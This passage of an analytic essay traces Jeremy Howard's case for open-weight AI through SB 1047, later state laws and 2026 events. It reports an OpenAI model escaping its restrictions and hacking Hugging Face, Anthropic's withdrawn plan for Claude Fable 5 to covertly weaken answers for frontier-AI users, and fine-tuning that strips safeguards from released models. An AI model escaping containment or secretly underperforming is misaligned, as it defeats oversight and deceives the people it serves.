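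Wiener's amendments of 5 June dealt with both flaws. They transferred responsibility for a model to anyone who fine-tuned it with more than 25 per cent of the original computing power, and they changed the comparison to exclude models with a limited duty exemption. As MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* described, they also replaced the duty to "reasonably exclude" a dangerous capability with a duty to "provide reasonable assurance" against it. The new text stated that reasonable assurance did not mean certainty.

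The same amendments removed the performance test and added the $100 million minimum, which largely answered the objection that the law might cover small developers. Mowshowitz complained in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* (2024) that this severely weakened the bill, because a developer who found a cheaper way to build an equally dangerous model would now escape it.

### Howard's argument for regulating systems

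On 17 June 2024 Howard turned from the bill's effects to its wording in *What policy makers need to know about AI*, which distinguished between releasing a model and deploying it. Releasing a model means giving its weights and code to someone else, while deploying it means running it as part of a system that receives inputs and acts on the outputs, whether for customers, like ChatGPT, or internally. Howard argued, as he had in 2023, that a model cannot harm anyone until someone uses it.

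He then applied this to how developers train language models. They first train a base model to predict missing words in huge amounts of text, which takes more than 99 per cent of the computing power. Then they fine-tune it to answer questions or do some other job. The bill defined an AI model as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs that "can influence physical or virtual environments". Howard argued that a base model does not fit this definition, because it only predicts words. Finished products do fit, but their makers may do so little training that they stay below the threshold. He concluded that the bill would cover almost none of the large models it was meant for.

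This reading was open to doubt, and a court might well have concluded that the legislature meant to include base models. The definition depended on what a model's outputs could do, and a base model's predictions can influence a computer system as soon as somebody connects them to one. The bill also required developers to protect model weights during training, before any product existed.

Howard thought the bill would be worse if it did include them. A developer can add safeguards to a system, but anyone who has the weights can retrain the model. His example was Qwen 2 72B, a Chinese model that called reports of detention camps in Xinjiang a lie. Developers outside the company fine-tuned it for about 0.03 per cent of its original training time, and the new version reported that China had detained an estimated one million or more Uyghurs and other Muslims. Under the 25 per cent rule, the original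 developer would still have been responsible for the new version's behaviour.

The Assembly Committee raised the same difficulty in its analysis for a hearing the next day. Leaked figures suggested that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes. OpenAI said that fine-tuning began to change a model's behaviour after 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, which is about one 65-millionth of the GPT-4 figure. The committee doubted that a developer could guarantee a model would stay safe after any modification below the fine-tuning threshold. Its solution was to let officials adjust the threshold as they learned more.

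These figures support Howard's claim that fine-tuning can cheaply change how a model behaves, but they do not show that it can cheaply give any model the ability to help build a biological weapon. Qwen 2 presumably already contained the information about Xinjiang, and fine-tuning changed which answers it gave. Before release, a developer could fine-tune its own model to test for dangerous knowledge, and the June text called for tests of this kind. Howard was therefore wrong to infer that no developer could release an open model under the bill. His argument applies to models with a dangerous capability that safeguards merely hide.

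Howard proposed replacing "model" with "system" throughout the bill. A system would be covered if training all its models, including any fine-tuning, had used more total computing power than the threshold. Developers could publish weights freely, but anyone who ran a covered system would have to test it and could add human oversight and automatic monitoring. He thought this would also keep Americans from having to rely on Chinese open models, which he already ranked among the strongest in the world.

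### What a systems rule would leave out

Two days later, in *The definition of 'Artificial Intelligence' in SB 1047* (2024), Howard described what he took to be the origin of the problem. Staff of the Assembly's privacy committee had told him about AB 2885, a bill to give California one definition of artificial intelligence. Its drafters had combined American and foreign definitions, all of which described systems, but SB 1047 applied the result to models. Howard took this as support for his proposed change.

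He also conceded that the main drawback of a systems rule was that it "would not stop a bad actor from intentionally causing harm" with a released model, and would only stop well-meaning people from causing harm by accident. Legislators had to choose between keeping large models inside big technology companies and making them available to good and bad users alike. Howard called this a question of values and said no politician had openly faced it.

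In the power-grid example, a systems rule would place no duty on the large company when it published the weights, or on the small firm if it only published its own version. The criminal would be breaking the rule by running a covered system without testing it, but that offence would hardly deter someone who had already decided to attack a power grid. Howard's distinction identifies who causes the harm most directly, but it gives no one a duty that would have prevented this attack. For prevention, he relies on the argument that wide access strengthens defence.

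The proposal might also have burdened the small businesses that Howard wanted to protect. If the small firm offered its model as an online service, the total computation behind that service would exceed 10^26 operations. The firm would have to meet the rules for a covered system, although it had spent only $50,000 and would have had no obligations under SB 1047. Howard could have avoided this by exempting small deployers, but then many systems built on large open models would have escaped regulation.

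A systems rule has an advantage where the danger depends on how people use a model. A hospital can test an AI system on its own records and patients, which the developer of a general-purpose model can't do in advance. Most of Howard's examples of harm were of this kind, such as racially biased policing software and Australia's Robodebt scheme, which wrongly cut people's social benefits. But SB 1047 was aimed at weapons and attacks that cause mass casualties, and the people most likely to do that kind of harm are the least likely to obey rules about deployment.

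### Amendments after Howard's posts

The legislature did not adopt Howard's proposal, and the final bill still placed its duties on whoever trained or released a covered model. It defined "artificial intelligence" as a machine-based system and no longer defined "AI model" separately, which partly corrected the mismatch he had described. But this change was already in the Assembly Committee's analysis for the hearing on 18 June, the day before he reported the origin of the definition.

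Some other changes addressed objections in Howard's April submission. The legislature narrowed the definition of a covered model, clarified the shutdown duty and made official guidance advisory. It also removed the proposed Frontier Model Division, which would have charged the fees he criticised. But many other people had made the same complaints, and the timing alone does not show that Howard influenced the changes. The sponsors' *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* credited conversations with industry, academics and open-source groups. The AI company Anthropic had asked for many of the August changes.

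In *SB 1047 is Amended*, Ball wrote that the bill would still make open-source frontier AI difficult, if not impossible, in the future, and that he wished its supporters would admit this. Mowshowitz came close to admitting it in August, when he accepted that the law might keep a developer from publishing weights if no reasonable precautions could make this safe. He thought such a developer ought to wait. By then the two sides largely agreed about how the bill would affect a truly dangerous open model. Mowshowitz considered this effect the purpose of the law, while its critics feared that it would leave the most powerful models in the hands of a few companies.

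### The veto and the laws that followed

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*. In his message, quoted in *Governor Newsom vetoed California's most controversial AI safety bill* (2024), he gave a reason close to Howard's, that the bill took no account of whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He also warned that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". This second objection was that SB 1047 covered too little, and it offered no particular support for open release.

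According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), Newsom then set up a working group on frontier models, whose work led to a new bill by Wiener, SB 53. The bill relies mainly on disclosure. In another analysis, the committee noted that developers would have to disclose whether they could shut a model down, but would not need to have that ability. An open developer could comply by stating that it had no control over copies other people had downloaded.

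SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A first violation will carry a fine of up to $1 million. The small firm in the power-grid example would fall far below that revenue threshold. A company like Meta would have to explain its safety practices whether or not it published its weights.

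Howard does not appear to have commented on either law. Both are closer than SB 1047 to the disclosure rules he recommended in 2023.

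## The dispute as open models grew more capable, 2025 and 2026

In 2023 Howard told governments they had time to study AI before regulating how companies develop it. By 2026, models could do far more, companies had published open models only months behind the best closed ones, and criminals were using some of them. Howard still reached the same conclusion, but he and his critics had more evidence.

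### The essay's forecasts after three years

METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of the longest task a model completes half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) that this length had grown from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours in November 2026, on a newer and harder set of tasks. The length was doubling about every 3.6 months.

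Most of these tasks involve software, while the estimate Howard cited, of less than a 1 per cent chance by 2043, was for transformative artificial general intelligence. That date is still 17 years away, and nothing has refuted the estimate yet. But progress at this speed makes it hard to defend more than 99 per cent confidence that such a system will not arrive by then.

Howard's "We have time" was also a claim about danger. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) did not regard any model of July 2023 as having the dangerous abilities it warned about. In June 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its newest models treated one of them, Claude Mythos 5, as able to significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic found it hard to be sure of this but applied the matching protections anyway. For this danger, then, the time to learn that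 Howard described lasted about three years.

His prediction that people with unrestricted use of a strong model would build the next one faster than everybody else has held up better. *Reading Anthropic on Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code added to Anthropic's codebase. In June Anthropic still saw no sustained doubling of its pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. By November METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

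Staff may also get a new model weeks before customers do. One chart shows AI spending per researcher climbing from about $150 a day in July 2026 to roughly $600 in late August. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) guessed from this increase that OpenAI's employees had gained access to the model the company later released as GPT-6 Astra.

Howard had expected licensing to create this imbalance. It appeared without a licensing law because companies kept their best models private and used them first, so opposing licensing was not enough to prevent what he feared.

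In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, published in August 2026, Scott Alexander estimated that open models were about six months behind those of the leading companies, and thought the lag had stayed there for several years. That is shorter than the year or two Ngo had considered ideal. Even if the lag stays constant, the difference in ability can grow. If the length of task that models can handle doubles every 3.6 months, a model six months ahead can manage tasks about three times as long. If it doubled only once a year, the same model could manage tasks about 1.4 times as long.

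Open developers keep up partly through distillation, training one model on another's outputs. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in a July 2026 company statement that distillation can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier. Distillation makes Howard's distinction between having a model and using a service less clear, since a rival can copy some of a model's ability by training on its answers to enough questions.

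Howard's claim that nobody could enforce limits on computing power is largely untested, because governments have not tried to police home computers as he feared. American controls on selling advanced chips to China offer a partial test. Amodei supports them but calls chip smuggling "rampant", so people evade even a rule about expensive data-centre equipment. He also believes that without American chips China cannot build more powerful models than the United States. The best open models of 2026 came from Chinese companies, not from volunteers pooling their gaming computers as Howard had imagined.

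### Howard's March interview

Tim Scarfe interviewed Howard for an episode dated 3 March 2026. Machine Learning Street Talk's *Vibe Coding is a Slot Machine* (2026) presents it mainly as a discussion of programming with AI. According to the transcript in *The Dangerous Illusion of AI Coding?*, Scarfe asked near the end about Howard's reply to the May 2023 extinction statement. Howard thought that people who shared his view had "probably won that". He said events had shown Eliezer Yudkowsky's work to be wrong at many levels, but did not say which events. He compared the work to a doomsday cult that nobody can refute unless it names a date.

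Scarfe pointed out that he and Howard had just spent much of the conversation explaining why AI was less powerful than people believed. Howard answered that his argument about power was an "even if" argument. He did not want to debate how powerful AI would become, because everyone was guessing. If it did become enormously powerful, he asked, would it be a good idea to let only Elon Musk or only Donald Trump have it?

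The "even if" form of the argument does not require Howard to forecast AI's power, but it leaves the question of misuse open. Giving everyone great power is safe only if defenders gain enough from it. Scarfe mentioned that Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, had argued that attack and defence were unequal, but then set the point aside to ask about data collection, and Howard never answered Hendrycks's point.

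Asked about the AI of the time, Howard said he worried most that people would become less capable by handing over work they would otherwise have learned from. He also worried that the American government could buy from companies the kind of database on citizens that it is not allowed to build itself, though he did not think AI had created this problem.

He doubted that language models could go far beyond their training data, called them "really bad at software engineering" and thought they might always be. In November METR found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people it tested on coding and optimisation tasks. But Howard had also asked whether a company should bet its product on code that nobody understood, which can't be determined from METR's tests.

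### Claude Fable 5 and the proposal of 10 June

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It also gave a small number of vetted partners the same underlying model, with some safeguards removed, as Mythos 5. In one paragraph of the system card, a long report on the models' tests and safeguards, Anthropic said that if people used Fable 5 to develop frontier language models, it would make the model less useful to them without telling them. It might alter their requests, steer the model's internal activity or use a lightly retrained version. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, according to the original wording quoted by Willison (2026).

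Howard responded on Twitter the next day. He proposed that the lab with the top-ranked model should agree not to use it for work on frontier AI, but let everyone else do so. He argued that the frontier would then stand still "by definition", and that the rule would prevent a dangerous imbalance of power. He accused Anthropic of using its best model for frontier research while promising to "sabotage" others who tried to do the same.

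He added that he did not want to slow AI's improvement of itself, but to "open it up and democratize it as much as possible". He argued that a company that had the best model and called for a slowdown should restrict itself first. *Reading Anthropic on Recursive Self-Improvement* noted that Anthropic had recently said it would support a coordinated international pause under certain conditions.

The proposal might not slow AI down. If lab A has the best model and stops using it for research, lab B, close behind, would still be allowed to use A's model and could build a better one. The frontier would then have advanced, and the restriction would pass to B. A could also continue its research with its second-best model. The rule would make the lead change hands more often and keep the labs closer together, which suits Howard's aim of spreading power better than the aim of slowing AI down.

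The rule would also require trusting the labs, because outsiders can see which public model ranks first but cannot easily see what a company's researchers run internally. A lab could escape the rule by keeping its strongest model unreleased, which would leave the public with less access than before.

Anthropic said in the system card that it feared speeding up other developers who might build equally risky systems without equally good safeguards. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* explained that such a ban restrains only customers who obey it.

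Researchers reacted angrily, including some who usually sided with the company. Dean Ball, the critic of SB 1047, said the policy strengthened the argument that labs had used AI safety as hype to justify monopoly (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). The company apologised, saying it had "made the wrong tradeoff", and made the restriction visible. According to the revised system card, users of Claude's own apps get a notice and an answer from an older model, Opus 4.8, when the restriction applies. API users by default get a refusal with a reason.

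"Sabotage" was a fair word for the original measure, because a researcher could have received a weakened answer, concluded that the idea was bad and dropped it. It fits the revised version poorly, because a user who knows about a refusal can go elsewhere. The change did not resolve Howard's larger complaint. Anthropic's staff had used Mythos 5 extensively before its release, and outsiders still could not use the public version for the same frontier work.

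Mowshowitz defended that difference in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. He called the secrecy a serious mistake but thought Anthropic had legitimate reasons, even if some were commercial, to keep others from using its models to develop frontier models. Howard objects to a company having the right to choose who may build the next generation of AI.

### The companies' open letter

In July 2026, some American officials were considering banning American businesses from using Chinese open models. Twenty-five companies and other organisations, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Mozilla and Hugging Face, responded on 24 July with a letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Howard's organisations, fast.ai and Answer.AI, were not among the original signatories. The letter had 235 signatories by 2 August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

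The letter conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since developers lose control of a published model and modified copies are hard to trace. It argued against prohibition because attackers already use advanced AI and defenders need models of comparable ability to detect and rehearse attacks. It also argued that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. These arguments resemble Howard's from 2023. The signatories added the commercial arguments that open models are cheaper and that customers who run their own do not depend on one supplier.

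Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that Google and OpenAI joined the letter within days, though both mostly sell closed models. Two days before the letter, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had described OpenAI and Anthropic as sharing the opposing position. Anthropic did not sign the letter.

Mowshowitz, in *AI #179 Part 2*, thought the signatures meant little because signing required the signatories to give up nothing. He also pointed to their interests. Nvidia sells the chips that run AI models, so it gains when the models themselves become cheap, and it does not publish its own chip software. This is a reason to give the signatories' word less weight, but it does not answer the letter's argument about defenders, which is equally strong or weak whoever makes it.

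That week's news also supported the claim that closed models can fail. An OpenAI model had escaped its restrictions and hacked Hugging Face, so keeping the weights private had not prevented a serious accident. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that the company had permanently deactivated the model, which would have been impossible if thousands of copies had been downloaded.

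Three days after the letter, Amodei said in a statement for Anthropic that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights, and that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop criminals. He agreed that open weights helped competition, but disputed that wide access necessarily favours defenders and thought it at least as likely to favour attackers. He wanted mandatory safety tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

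### Who opposes open weights

Supporters of the letter suspected that AI safety advocates were behind the threat of a ban. Alexander looked for the opposition and found that "nobody's admitted to it". Some officials disliked open models because the best ones were Chinese, but had not asked for a full ban. Most AI safety organisations were quietly neutral, and he knew of none that had made the issue central to its campaigning. A few had proposed policies that would, as a side effect, rule out some open models. He found Amodei's support for open models "that don't have dangerous capabilities" ambiguous, because the industry expected open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year.

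Alexander himself was neutral. He expected open weights to prove unsustainable but did not want to campaign against them. He argued that governments rarely act before a disaster and act forcefully after one, so safety advocates should save their influence for dangers that give no warning, such as a superintelligent AI that hides its intentions. He thought criminal hacking gives plenty of warning. He expected bioterrorism to do so too, because AI would make attackers twice as effective before it made them a thousand times as effective, and the first deaths would bring a ban. He also granted the open side's main point, that open weights are one of the few ways people could own their AI outright instead of using it on a company's terms.

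Alexander acknowledged that his plan could fail because bioterrorism is so rare that nobody may attempt it between the mild stage and the catastrophic one. Going from twice to a thousand times as effective takes about nine doublings. If attackers' effectiveness doubled as fast as the task lengths METR measures, which nobody has shown, this would take about two years and eight months. A ban after the first attack would also leave every previously published model in circulation. His plan works only if the warning comes before developers release the most dangerous models, and if foreign developers stop too.

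### Mowshowitz's argument about the law

In the same newsletter, Mowshowitz discussed the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that would turn much of the California and New York approach into federal law. By his preliminary account, it included a licensing scheme, but only for companies with very large revenues and AI spending. Some critics had called the bill awful because a regulator could later lower the thresholds until they covered open models.

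He replied that no law can satisfy such critics and also deal with catastrophic risks such as cyberattacks. To satisfy them, a law would have to guarantee that anyone may publish any open model, whatever the government learns about it, including any model that could cause a catastrophe by itself.

An advocate of open weights can accept this logic but reject its premise. Howard wants governments to secure laboratories, DNA printers and other infrastructure, so that a published model would not be enough to carry out an attack. Mowshowitz expected such defences to fail once models became capable enough, because people can prepare only for the attacks they think of. He admitted that this threshold had turned out to be higher than he expected. Ball, who had opposed SB 1047 when the dangers it addressed were mostly hypothetical, now wrote that many of them were "manifestly happening in the real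 world".

Mowshowitz also described a way to get some of the benefits of openness without publishing a model's weights. A company could let outside researchers inspect the weights and the model's internal activity under supervision. This would address Howard's argument that independent experts must be able to study the best models, but not the rest of his case, because the company would still choose the researchers and could withdraw their access.

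### Cyberattacks and repairs

The NCSC, Britain's national cyber security agency, had forecast that through 2027 most attacker groups would use or adapt commercial and open models, and that AI would make intrusions more numerous and more harmful but would not create new kinds. Events in the autumn of 2026 largely fitted this forecast. On 24 November the agency reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers had paired automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold model access. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before. The agency thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

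Both sides can use this report. Open models did help criminals, as Howard's critics predicted, but criminals also paid for access to services that were supposed to keep them out. If ordinary precautions stop nearly all the attacks, defence is still possible at the current level of ability. But many organisations do not take those precautions, and a persistent attacker with low costs can target all of those organisations.

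AI can help defenders directly. *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, by Britain's AI Security Institute and the NCSC, lists making systems harder to attack and detecting threats among AI's uses. But fixing flaws takes longer than finding them. Anthropic gives Mythos 5 to defenders of important software through Project Glasswing. Infosecurity Magazine reported in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) that the company's public list showed 217 flaws as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to the software's maintainers, so about 4 per cent of the total had a fix.

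This is a problem for Howard's view that wide access makes everyone safer. An attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw and can use it as soon as a model finds it, while a defender has to write a repair, test it and persuade users to install it. Giving more people a strong model would let both sides find flaws faster, but it would help defenders only if it also sped up repairs. The same figures also count against relying on restricted access, because a head start for selected defenders is worth little if maintainers cannot use the time to repair flaws.

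### Biological weapons

Amodei expected attackers to have the greatest advantage in biology. He argued that a capable model might quickly help someone turn a dangerous virus into a weapon, while producing and distributing a defence would take years even in the best case.

Much of the detailed evidence comes from tests of closed models. For part of its testing of Mythos 5, Anthropic used a version trained without the usual refusals. The results are relevant to open weights because users can strip the safeguards from a published model. In one exercise, six biologists with doctorates each worked with an expert in language models to plan a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Three of the six teams included a specialist in plant disease, but two of the other teams produced better plans than all three teams with specialists.

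The exercise was small, and the participants wrote plans without carrying them out in a laboratory. In other tests the model made calculation errors, confidently stated invented figures and struggled to produce original ideas. Anthropic concluded that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons, but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. If open models stay six months to a year behind, one with similar abilities could appear between December 2026 and mid-2027.

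The system card also supports Howard's oldest objection to secrecy. Anthropic thought a sophisticated, well-funded state would have "a significant chance" of gaining access to the model's unrestricted biological abilities if it made a determined attempt, for example by stealing the weights, though the company did not believe states were prioritizing such attempts. But publishing the weights would give the same abilities to people who could not steal them.
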